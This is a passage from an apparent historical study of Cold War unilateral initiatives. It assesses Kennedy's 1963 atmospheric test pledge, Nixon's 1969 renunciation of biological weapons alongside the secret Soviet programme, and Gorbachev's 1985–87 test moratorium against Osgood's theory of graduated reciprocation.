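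When Kennedy announced in March 1962 that atmospheric tests would resume, he spoke of secret Soviet preparations and said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. By April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any treaty that did not let the United States test below some threshold of detection. But Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought that having no treaty was riskier than having one with imperfect inspection.

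One way around the dispute was to concentrate on atmospheric tests, which both sides generally thought they could detect without entering each other's territory. Kennedy's next offer was about these tests.

### Kennedy's speech and what followed

The second attempt began with a graduation speech in Washington on 10 June 1963. In *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) described the United States and the Soviet Union as caught in a "cycle in which suspicion on one side breeds suspicion on the other". He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union and reminded them that it had lost at least 20 million people in the Second World War. But he still blamed world tension primarily on the Communist drive to impose a system on others.

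Kennedy then announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow on a comprehensive test ban. He also pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" and would not be the first to resume.

The promise did not cover underground tests. It held only as long as no other state tested in the atmosphere, so, taken literally, a French or Chinese atmospheric test would have released the United States from it. Later accounts are often less precise. Matthew Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, describes a halt to nuclear testing without mentioning that it applied only to the atmosphere.

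The Soviet response was quick. According to Bunn, the government turned off its radio jammers so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in Pravda and Izvestia. Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that no president since Roosevelt had given a better one, a remark that the Council on Foreign Relations sets beside the Columbus Dispatch's verdict, "appeasement cue". The main steps of the next year or so were these:

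| Date | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy promises not to test in the atmosphere while others refrain | Unilateral, with a condition |
| June 1963 | The Soviet Union stops jamming and prints the speech | Reciprocal |
| 15 June | Khrushchev orders an end to the production of strategic bombers | Reciprocal, in a different field |
| June to August | The Soviet Union does not test, but announces no halt | Reciprocal, if it was a response at all |
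| 20 June | The two governments agree to set up a hotline | Negotiated |
| 2 July | Khrushchev accepts the idea of a ban that excludes underground tests | Reciprocal, within a negotiation |
| 5 August | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty | Negotiated |
| Later in 1963 | Both governments declare that they will keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit | Unilateral declarations in identical terms, after talks |
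| Late 1963 to 1964 | Both freeze or trim their military budgets | Reciprocal, after private talks |
| Late 1963 to 1964 | Both withdraw some troops from Germany | Reciprocal, after private talks |
| 20 April 1964 | Both announce cuts in the production of fissile material | Reciprocal, after private talks |

The hotline, often cited in accounts of the episode, is a weak example of reciprocation because Kennedy described it in the speech as an arrangement the two sides had already proposed. The bomber decision is better evidence, because Khrushchev made it on his own authority and in an area Kennedy had not mentioned. It is less clear how much the decision weakened the Soviet military, since both countries were by then relying increasingly on missiles.

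Fissile material is the plutonium and enriched uranium used to make warheads. Lyndon Johnson, president since Kennedy's murder in November 1963, announced the American reduction on the same day that Khrushchev announced the Soviet one. Together with earlier cuts, the American reduction would lower the country's production of enriched uranium by 40% and of plutonium by 20%. Bunn and Holloway put the troop withdrawals at about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American soldiers. No inspectors verified any of these measures, and the two sides had not negotiated them in detail. Khrushchev called the practice "a policy of reciprocal example".

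### Etzioni's experiment

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "The Kennedy Experiment" in a 1967 article and treated it as a test of the psychological theory behind proposals like Osgood's. Events in the summer of 1963 followed roughly the order the theory predicts: an American gesture, then Soviet ones, then a treaty.

In passages reprinted by Clinton St. Quarterly, Etzioni reported that the Soviet Union did not take advantage of the American initiatives, as the theory's critics had expected it to. He wrote that the administration instead faced a difficulty it had not foreseen, because the Soviets answered American initiatives and also offered their own. The administration then had to respond in kind or weaken the new mood, but if it responded every time it "could lose control of the experiment".

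In Etzioni's account, the theory passed its test, but the Kennedy administration had halted the process by autumn, mostly for reasons on the Western side. The administration believed that public hopes for further measures were running too high. Allies, above all West Germany, objected more and more bitterly. An election year was also approaching, and Kennedy's advisers did not seem to want more accommodation with Moscow before it.

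West German anxiety went back some years. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, describe how Chancellor Konrad Adenauer sought reassurance in 1961 that the Western alliance still had overwhelming nuclear superiority. An ally that depends on American superiority has reason to fear any step the United States takes to reduce it. Osgood's rules focus on the initiator and the rival, and offer much less guidance on frightened allies.

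Soviet behaviour also changed in the autumn, which Etzioni's list of reasons omits. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, divide Soviet propaganda on the subject into a hardening from March to May 1963, restraint from June to October, and a renewed stiffening from October to the following April. The restraint began in the month of Kennedy's speech, which supports Etzioni on one point, but the stiffening from October makes it harder to attribute the whole stall to American politics.

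Matthew Bunn has a different objection. He argues in his Belfer Center article that Etzioni missed the initiatives that continued under Johnson. Bunn's father George, an arms control negotiator, discussed some of them in *Missile Limitation*, where he argued that ending the missile race would take a continuing series of agreements between the two countries rather than a single treaty. If the fissile-material, budget and troop measures count, the process lasted most of a year beyond the autumn of 1963 and was sturdier than Etzioni supposed. But by then each government sounded out the other before announcing anything, which made the process a less pure case of GRIT, closer to informal bargaining than to one side persisting without a response.

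The events of 1963 did not test that persistence, because the Soviets responded within days. It is also uncertain whether Kennedy planned a series of steps. Matthew Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said years later that he himself had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind after the speech. These accounts could both be true. A rival's reaction can support the theory even if the initiator has never read it, but if Bundy is right, the first step went well without being part of a graduated plan that could be evaluated.

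The first step was also conditional, because Kennedy could resume testing as soon as the Soviet Union tested. Bunn and Holloway find the language of the speech close to GRIT, because Kennedy was trying to change the Soviet image of the United States as an enemy, but they group the test pledge with the conditional halts of 1958.

### Other reasons for the thaw

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war and gave both leaders a motive to reduce the danger. Goodby, who worked on the test ban in the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, writes that the crisis is generally thought to be the main reason for Khrushchev's renewed interest in a ban. It explains the timing less well. In the months after the crisis, the talks broke down again over inspection, Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban, and Soviet propaganda grew harsher. The change came in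 June and July 1963, after secret messages between the leaders and then Kennedy's speech.

The Soviet Union's quarrel with China is a possible motive that better fits the treaty's timing. Soviet and Chinese delegations were arguing in Moscow that July at almost the same time as Harriman was negotiating there. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty so that he could isolate the Chinese as opponents of a popular cause. But earlier that year Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, had argued that the split would leave Khrushchev too preoccupied to take new talks seriously. Thompson was wrong, though his mistake shows that the link between the split and a treaty was less obvious then than it is in hindsight.

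Kennedy also hoped that a test ban would put pressure on China to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and he told Harriman to find out whether the Soviets would consider joint action against it. Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion. The two governments could thus want the same treaty for reasons that had little to do with mutual trust.

Diplomacy on a limited test ban began well before the speech. American officials had raised the idea as early as 1959, and the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty on 27 August 1962. In the spring of 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan proposed sending special envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev had accepted the talks before Kennedy spoke, since Kennedy announced them in the same speech, and Kennedy's staff had consulted the Soviets informally about what he would say. The pledge therefore cannot have caused the talks, but it may have affected what happened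 at them. Khrushchev had refused a limited ban until late spring, and he accepted one on 2 July, after the speech. Goodby, who knew the earlier diplomacy at first hand, still counts the pledge among the principal factors.

The least flattering explanation is that restraint by then required little sacrifice. The United States and the Soviet Union had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and their scientists had plenty of results to study. Eight weeks without a Soviet test, so soon after that series, prove very little. The treaty also allowed underground testing, so it restricted the superpowers less than a complete ban would have, and even a government that meant to go on arming could have signed it. Like the small step in the Norland example, which most exploiters would reciprocate, the treaty was worth having but gave each side little evidence of the other's intentions.

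Khrushchev's earlier troop cuts suggest that a large step may also go unanswered. Between 1953 and 1961 he cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men, a much greater sacrifice than the American step that the Soviet Union answered in 1963. The Eisenhower administration did not reciprocate. It dismissed the cuts as propaganda, forced on him by economic conditions and of little importance in an age of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev was also boasting about his missiles at the time, which broke Osgood's rule against mixing conciliation with threats. In 1961, after Kennedy called up reserves and asked for more missiles during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev publicly abandoned the latest round of reductions.

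The speech probably hastened an agreement that both governments already had reasons to want, and it improved the mood in which they negotiated. That is a real but modest success for conciliation. The speech's effect is hard to isolate because many other causes operated in the same few months, and the Kennedy experiment had no control case in which Khrushchev faced the same crisis and the same quarrel with China without hearing the speech.

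### Tests before and after

| Period | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| 1953 to 1958 | 231 in the atmosphere by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain |
| During the moratorium | None by those three; France begins testing in 1960 |
| 1961 and 1962 | More than 200 by the United States and the Soviet Union |
| After the treaty | None in the atmosphere by its three original signatories; 50 there by France and 23 by China |

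Before the informal moratorium of 1958, atmospheric tests averaged about 38 a year. In 1961 and 1962 the two superpowers carried out more than 100 tests a year, including underground tests. The moratorium reduced testing only briefly, and the rush to test before and after it may have cancelled much of the benefit.

The treaty lasted, and it ended atmospheric testing by the countries that had done nearly all of it, which stopped most of the fallout. American health agencies tentatively estimated in a 2001 study that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States, so the treaty was a considerable gain for public health even if it did nothing else.

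The treaty did not stop the development of weapons. To secure the support of the Joint Chiefs, the White House accepted their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand underground tests before stopping in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who judged that the treaty did little to limit the superpower arms race but helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty did not deter China, which exploded its first device in October 1964.

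Missile building also continued. Wenger and Suri point out that the arms race went on through the 1960s, even though each side could already destroy the other, because governments and their allies still saw political value in superiority. The United States stopped adding to its long-range missiles in 1966 but began fitting them with several warheads each.

Kennedy and Khrushchev, then, mainly reversed the tension between their countries. The cutbacks in fissile material are the best candidate for an exception, since both governments did produce less of a material used in bombs. But Johnson presented the American cut as matching production to need. The United States was slowing the growth of a stockpile it already considered sufficient, and it did not promise to shrink it.

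Even these steps depended on the leaders and circumstances of the moment. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and the United States escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965. The exchange of unilateral measures ended, and Soviet force levels rose again.

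## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, which spread disease or natural poisons. Unlike Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests, his decision required nothing of the Soviet Union in return. Less than three years later, the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning the weapons. While its diplomats worked on the text, other Soviet officials were planning the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

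### What Nixon gave up and why

Nixon announced the decision on 25 November, in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). The United States renounced the use of all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and the Defense Department was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Research would continue only for defensive purposes, such as immunisation. Nixon also supported the principles of a British draft treaty and hoped "that other nations will follow suit".

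Nixon treated chemical weapons differently from biological ones. The United States promised not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals, but it kept a chemical arsenal as a deterrent. The promise did not cover the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) trace the renunciation to a review that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, launched in May 1969. The President's Science Advisory Committee reported that germs act slowly, deteriorate in storage and have unpredictable effects. The United States could also retaliate with its large and more reliable nuclear arsenal. In November the National Security Council judged the retaliatory value of biological weapons "not great".

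Extensive trials on land and at sea had satisfied the Army that it could mount a large-scale biological attack. The trials also gave Washington a reason to worry about other countries, since the CIA had reported in 1964 that even many less developed states could acquire some chemical or biological capability. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker suggests that Nixon wanted to persuade such states that biological weapons were not worth the effort, a message Tucker calls misleading.

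Nixon was also under political pressure, most of it about chemical agents. Some 5,000 scientists signed a petition demanding a review of American policy and an end to the use of herbicides in Vietnam. Open-air tests of the nerve agent VX and the dumping of chemical weapons at sea caused further controversy, and Soviet delegates called the American use of chemical agents in Vietnam "a crime against humanity". Renouncing biological weapons let Nixon answer some of this criticism while losing little of military value. He privately dismissed the resulting treaty and left the renunciation out of his memoirs.

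### Destroying the stocks in public

Much of this fits Osgood's rules. Nixon kept the nuclear arsenal, invited others to follow and did not wait for a reply. But he took one large step instead of a graduated series, apparently without telling Moscow first, and his government was slow to carry it out.

Bidgood and Revill date the start of destruction and conversion to July 1971, about 20 months after the announcement. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal, and the government published more about its chemical and biological research. In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, led a team of four to former weapons facilities that were becoming cancer research laboratories. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Petrovsky complained of the visit's "superficiality". Nicholas Wade, a reporter for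 *Science*, observed that the conversion had hardly begun and that the building looked much as the Army had left it.

Even a better visit would have proved only that the Army had stopped work in the buildings the team saw, and a suspicious visitor could still believe that the work had moved elsewhere. The visit also came too late to affect the main Soviet decisions, because by then the Soviet government had signed the treaty and secretly ordered a new weapons programme.

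### The treaty

For years the Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In July 1968 Britain had suggested starting with a biological ban, which might be easier to reach. Separate treaties suited the United States, which did not want another argument about tear gas.

In August 1970 American diplomats reported signs that the Soviet Union might change its position, and by the end of March 1971 the Soviets had submitted a draft treaty covering only biological and toxin weapons. The two countries then settled most of the text between themselves. On 5 August 1971 they released identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

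Bidgood and Revill think that Nixon's decision helped build momentum for the convention. It was not the only cause, since Britain had already proposed one and the American and Soviet governments wanted to clear the way for nuclear talks that mattered more to them. The convention was weaker than it might have been. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research that Britain had proposed. The text they agreed on did not provide for routine inspections.

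### The secret programme

The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since about 1928, but by the late 1960s the work was stagnating. Most senior defence officials thought nuclear weapons were far more useful. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose doctrines displaced genetics. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the later programme, claimed that the military command had considered closing the old one.

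Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, helped to save the Soviet biological weapons programme. He wanted Soviet biology to catch up with Western genetic engineering, and in 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the new techniques were vital to national defence. He is said to have remarked that nobody there would pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas admits the remark may be apocryphal. Ovchinnikov's main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme.

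The sources do not agree on exactly when the leadership decided. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, and the Virtual Biosecurity Center dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971. A top-secret edict of 1971 created Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which reported to the military. The public and secret decisions overlapped:

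| Date | In public | In secret |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | |
| 1970 to early 1971 | Moscow moves towards a separate biological treaty | Ovchinnikov reportedly argues for new biological weapons |
| 1971 | The superpowers release identical draft treaties | The Soviet leadership orders the creation of Biopreparat |
| April 1972 | The Soviet Union signs the convention | The expansion is under way |
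| March 1975 | The convention enters into force | The Soviet programme continues in violation of it |

Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the scale of the Soviet effort at five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants. Soviet scientists had made weapons from nine disease agents and toxins in the first programme. Zilinskas lists 15 for the second, including smallpox, plague, the Marburg virus and several livestock diseases. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages.

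The full extent of the programme remained secret until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The first, Vladimir Pasechnik, described it to British and American intelligence officers. Soviet papers published by the National Security Archive show that the foreign and defence ministers discussed concealing it, even as Mikhail Gorbachev was promoting openness. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry, reported to Gorbachev on biological weapons in May 1990.

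President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered an end to the programme. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September on access to the facilities, but Russia broke its promise and kept the military institutes closed. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again claimed that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

### Exploitation or disbelief

The Soviet Union exploited the treaty by signing a ban that it was already preparing to break. It went ahead partly because it had a good chance of keeping the programme secret. Secret weapons also offered the advantage of surprise, because no enemy could prepare for them. Zilinskas repeats a remark attributed to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in 1971, that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and meanwhile continue massive military programmes.

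Whether Moscow exploited Nixon's restraint is less clear, because some of its motives for pursuing biological weapons had nothing to do with him. Soviet biologists wanted money for their field, and Soviet generals tended to copy any new Western technology. Soviet and Chinese troops had also fought on their border in 1969. When Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg asked former weapons scientists how the army would have used the weapons, many answered that the target was China, a motive no American promise could have removed.

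Many Soviet officials seem to have believed that the American programme continued. All the former scientists interviewed about their work in secret laboratories had heard at KGB briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude. Sergei Rogov, a leading Russian specialist on the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them.

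Zilinskas thinks that senior Soviet intelligence officers must have seen raw reports showing that the American programme had ended, but did not necessarily pass them on. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals to get money for weapons. If he is right, some of the people who spread the suspicion knew it was false. His account of the Soviet reasoning is partly inference, because the records of the decision are still classified and the scientists he interviewed lacked the clearances to know how their superiors had reached it.

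### The deception claim

American intelligence may have made the suspicion worse. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and a specialist on the Soviet Union, raised the possibility that American officers had been too clever in deceiving the Soviets. According to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and his co-author describe a covert campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the Americans had a clandestine biological weapons programme. They call it "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped.

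The mechanism is plausible, because destroying weapons in public looks like part of a trick if the government's spies are also hinting at a hidden programme.

There is little evidence that the campaign changed Soviet policy. Garthoff reported that a Soviet decree of 17 August 1967 had reviewed signs of an extensive American chemical and biological programme and called for Soviet preparations in response. He could not obtain the decree and found only a reference to it in the index of closed files. The decree also came more than two years before Nixon's announcement, when the United States still had an offensive programme, so Soviet leaders did not need false information to be alarmed.

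The deception therefore probably did not cause the expansion, which had determined supporters with their own reasons. It could have had more effect on the debate inside the Soviet Defence Ministry. Nixon's decision gave officers who thought biological weapons useless a good argument, since the Americans had tested the weapons at length and then given them up. Smirnov probably replied that the United States had only moved the work to companies and universities. Any American hint of a secret programme would have made that reply harder to refute.

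### What the United States lost

The renunciation itself did the United States little harm, because the country could still answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and American anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox. If Nixon had kept the offensive programme, Soviet planners would have had a real American programme to match as well as the one they imagined.

The danger came from not knowing what the Soviet Union was doing. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet planners may have considered spreading smallpox or plague among the survivors of a nuclear war, and he judges that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared. Nixon had sensibly kept defensive research, but American scientists could not develop defences against engineered strains they did not know about. False confidence in the Biological Weapons Convention may have hurt the United States more than giving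 up its own biological weapons did.

The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, which limited how much the decision could reassure Moscow. American advisers thought the weapons nearly useless beside nuclear ones, so even a hostile government might well have given them up. The Soviet signature on a treaty without routine inspections was also weak evidence of peaceful intent.

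A larger sacrifice might not have worked either. If Nixon had also destroyed the chemical arsenal, he would have given up something the military valued, but Soviet officers could still have suspected secret laboratories. To change their minds, he would have had to let them inspect sites of their choosing, and perhaps stop his own intelligence services from suggesting that such laboratories existed.

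The renunciation impressed other governments more easily than it did the Soviet Union. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish disarmament ambassador, described it in 1970 as the only true disarmament since the Second World War that had eliminated weapons from arsenals. Countries without biological weapons were among those Nixon most wanted to influence, and they had less reason than Soviet generals to insist that the American programme still existed.

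## Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

Kennedy's pledge drew a Soviet answer within days, and Nixon's renunciation did not depend on one. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, stopped nuclear tests that August, but the United States did not follow. It carried out more than 20 tests in the 19 months before the Soviet Union resumed. Gorbachev's moratorium is therefore a good test of Osgood's rule that the initiator should continue for a considerable period without an answer.

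### Two letters in July 1985

Gorbachev took his first unilateral step in April 1985, when he froze the deployment of Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe until November and invited the United States to stop deploying its own. The Reagan administration refused because the Soviet Union already had many more such missiles in place and a freeze would have preserved its lead.

The test moratorium began partly as an American idea. A research centre in Washington had asked the Reagan administration for one and received a refusal dated 31 December 1984, so in January it wrote to Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, the Soviets ignored the letter until April, when their ambassador brought a reply to the centre's office. Moscow was ready to stop testing on 6 August, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, but might cancel the moratorium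 if the United States did not join.

On 10 June Gorbachev proposed a joint moratorium to President Reagan in a private letter. Secretary of State George Shultz passed it on with a covering note, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, in which he remarked that at first glance the letter contained nothing "particularly new". On 28 July Gorbachev wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop testing alone.

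Gorbachev made the decision to halt nuclear tests public the next day. Safronchuk (1985), a Soviet diplomat, circulated the statement at the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. The halt would run from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also refrained from testing. Gorbachev asked the Americans to stop testing on 6 August too, a more specific request than Osgood's rules allow.

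Reagan had meanwhile written to Gorbachev to invite Soviet experts to the American test site in Nevada, where they could measure the force of an explosion. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, noted on 18 July in *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (1985) that the State Department already had instructions to prepare the invitation, so it did not begin as an answer to the moratorium. But Bidgood and Revill found in the declassified record that when Gorbachev's letter arrived, officials hurried to publish the invitation "as a counter to the Soviet ploy". A White House spokesman announced it just before Gorbachev announced the moratorium.

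Gorbachev then renewed the moratorium several times, on changing terms:

| Announced | Occasion | To last until |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 1985 | Public statement | 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States stopped |
| 15 January 1986 | Plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 | 31 March 1986 |
| March 1986 | Letter to six leaders who had appealed for a halt | The next American test after 31 March |
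| 14 May 1986 | Television address on the Chernobyl accident | 6 August 1986 |
| 18 August 1986 | Television address | 1 January 1987 |
| January 1987 | Message to the UN Secretary-General | The first American test of 1987 |

The United States tested again in the spring of 1986, which released Gorbachev from his March promise, but he still did not resume testing. The Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987, after another American test earlier that month.

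### Why Washington refused

Reagan had settled American policy on a test ban three years before Gorbachev's moratorium. In a secret directive of August 1982 (now in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)* folder), he called testing "indispensable to a credible nuclear deterrent". He kept a complete ban as a long-term aim, for when both sides had made deep cuts and the United States relied less on nuclear weapons. He also thought a ban might favour the Soviet Union even if it complied. In December 1985 he repeated that the United States would have to test as long as it and its allies depended on these weapons. Gorbachev could therefore hardly have persuaded him to stop American tests by presenting the Soviet moratorium more skilfully.

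American officials also distrusted the timing. Some believed the Soviet Union had just carried out an unusually large number of tests. Reagan told reporters in August that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would prevent the Americans from catching up. He said the United States could join a permanent ban once it had matched the Soviets. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reports that a White House spokesman quickly explained that this was not a new initiative.

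This objection was reasonable in August 1985, when Gorbachev had promised less than five months without a test. A country that has just finished a series of tests can easily pause for that long, as the nuclear powers had shown in 1958. But the objection weakened with each extension, because Soviet weapons designers who had nothing left to test in the summer of 1985 would probably have had something by the end of 1986.

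The two countries were also at different stages of modernisation. In 1981 Reagan had revived the B-1 bomber and announced plans to deploy the MX missile and put nuclear cruise missiles on submarines. The Soviet programme had started earlier and had slowed by 1985, so a halt would probably have held back the Americans more.

Some officials suspected that Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence plan. One of its projects, a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, required underground tests. The suspicion had some basis, since a Soviet paper for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 described how limits on testing could restrict American work on directed-energy weapons. This does not show that Gorbachev was acting in bad faith, because a frightened government would have had as much reason as a predatory one to want the programme stopped.

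The dispute over verification predated Gorbachev's moratorium. In the 1970s the two governments had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States had ratified neither. Reagan's officials thought the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit, and they wanted to place instruments within a few metres of the larger Soviet devices. The Soviets repeatedly refused to discuss this in 1983 and 1984. Many in the administration also remembered that Khrushchev had abruptly ended the earlier moratorium in 1961. Matlock recalled that they were determined "never to be taken in again".

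Gorbachev partly answered American doubts about verification in 1986, when he allowed American monitoring equipment near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and said he did not object to international verification of a ban. American officials continued to cite verification as a reason to refuse. Their demand for measurements beside the device was better suited to enforcing a limit on the size of tests than a complete ban, which requires proof only that an explosion took place. However, small explosions were still hard to detect, and the administration did not believe that either country could yet monitor a ban reliably.

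### Publicity as evidence of bad faith

The way Gorbachev announced the moratorium made Washington more suspicious. According to Matlock, when Soviet governments expected no agreement, they typically announced a proposal publicly as they delivered it. The State Department helped draft a reply, now in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (5)* folder, in which Reagan would have told Gorbachev that the handling seemed "more appropriate to propaganda use" than to serious negotiation. The draft also expressed "some surprise" at the announcement, although the department had earlier told the White House that one was widely expected.

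Reagan's advisers also considered public opinion. The draft reply proposed private talks between representatives of the two leaders. Matlock wrote a memorandum for the national security adviser to send to Reagan, arguing that such talks might break the deadlock over verification and that a refusal by Gorbachev would strengthen the American "public posture."

These reactions expose a weakness in Osgood's rule about announcing each step in advance, because American officials took the publicity as a sign that Gorbachev was not serious. Bidgood and Revill recommend discussing an initiative privately with the rival first. Gorbachev had privately proposed a joint halt in June, but he gave Reagan only a day's private notice that he would stop alone.

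### The invitation to Nevada

Reagan attached no conditions to his invitation. Soviet experts could bring any instruments they thought necessary, and he did not require a return visit. One could call the invitation an American unilateral initiative, since it offered openness and left Moscow free to decide how to respond.

Gorbachev had asked Reagan to stop testing, and Reagan had instead offered to let him watch a test. The Soviet government saw the offer as an evasion, and TASS, the Soviet news agency, dismissed the visit as a distraction from American reluctance to agree on limits. Gorbachev was still scornful a year later. In a speech on 18 August 1986, preserved in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder, he said the Americans had "invited us to Nevada to see how it is done." He also counted 18 American explosions since the moratorium began, three of them unannounced, and accused the United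 States of timing its tests to coincide with Soviet initiatives.

The Americans wanted reliable measurement before they would accept new limits. The Soviets wanted the limits first and thought that talk of measurement was an excuse to go on testing. In a draft letter to Eduard Shevardnadze, the new Soviet foreign minister, Shultz wrote that he expected some people in Moscow to treat American concern about verification as propaganda or an attempt to collect intelligence, and insisted that it was neither.

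### Signs of a cost in Moscow

American analysts had some evidence by August 1986 that the moratorium was a real sacrifice. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the United States government, gathered several hints of Soviet unease. General Nikolai Chervov, an arms control spokesman for the Soviet General Staff, told Hungarian radio that a country that keeps testing gains information while the other falls behind. Vadim Zagladin, a party official, called the halt a "risky step". The commentator Aleksandr Bovin said on Soviet television that he was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it".

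Officials who want foreigners to admire a sacrifice have reason to exaggerate it, and all three men spoke through state-controlled media. But Gorbachev also used two television addresses in 1986 to reassure Soviet citizens that he was not endangering the country. The day after the second, party leaders summoned media officials to the Central Committee and told them how to present the decision. Most of the leaders present dealt with domestic affairs, which suggests that they were worried about opinion at home.

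The same analysts thought Gorbachev extended the halt mainly to encourage Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. American officials who saw the publicity as proof of insincerity tended to overlook the possibility that he was making propaganda and giving up something valuable at the same time.

Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons had similarly mixed motives. According to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), the officials who drafted it expected the Americans to refuse and hoped to score propaganda points. Gorbachev thought that Reagan might accept, and used the plan to commit his own military to deep cuts. In April he asked visiting members of Congress why, if it was propaganda, they did not "catch Gorbachev at his word".

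Reagan treated Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons more generously than the test moratorium, even though Gorbachev made the plan public only a day after sending it to him. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, thought the plan was meant to kill the Strategic Defense Initiative. Reagan wrote in his diary that he had refused to let his advisers label it a publicity stunt. He had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but did not want to stop testing them. His response to each proposal seems to have depended more on whether he liked its content than on how Gorbachev delivered it.

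### What followed the moratorium

Gorbachev did not get a joint halt or any new binding limit on tests while the moratorium lasted, but the two governments began to discuss testing. Their experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987. In September 1987 the governments agreed to open stage-by-stage negotiations on testing that December.

Soviet and American experts visited each other's test sites in January 1988. Later that year the two countries carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. They ratified the two threshold treaties in 1990, more than a decade after signing them. These steps advanced verification but hardly restrained testing, because both governments already claimed to observe the treaties' 150-kiloton limit.

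Bidgood and Revill think that the moratorium helped revive discussion of test limits and prepared the way for these agreements. But the order of events was closer to what the Americans wanted than to what the Soviets wanted. In his draft letter of August 1985, Shultz had proposed visits by experts and, if those went well, ratification of the two treaties together with an announcement of talks on a lower limit. Gorbachev had wanted to stop all tests at once, but he accepted a process that began with the kind of visit TASS had dismissed.

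Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman concluded in a 1990 study, cited by Bidgood and Revill, that the moratorium also improved the Soviet image among the American public, American allies and a few officials in the Reagan administration. In early 1986 the House of Representatives passed a resolution favouring a test ban, which encouraged Gorbachev's aides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. But the Senate had already endorsed a ban, and Reagan opposed the House resolution and went on testing. An elected government with a free press should have been unusually open to the public pressure on which Osgood relied, yet 19 months of it did not stop American testing.

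### Because of restraint or in spite of it

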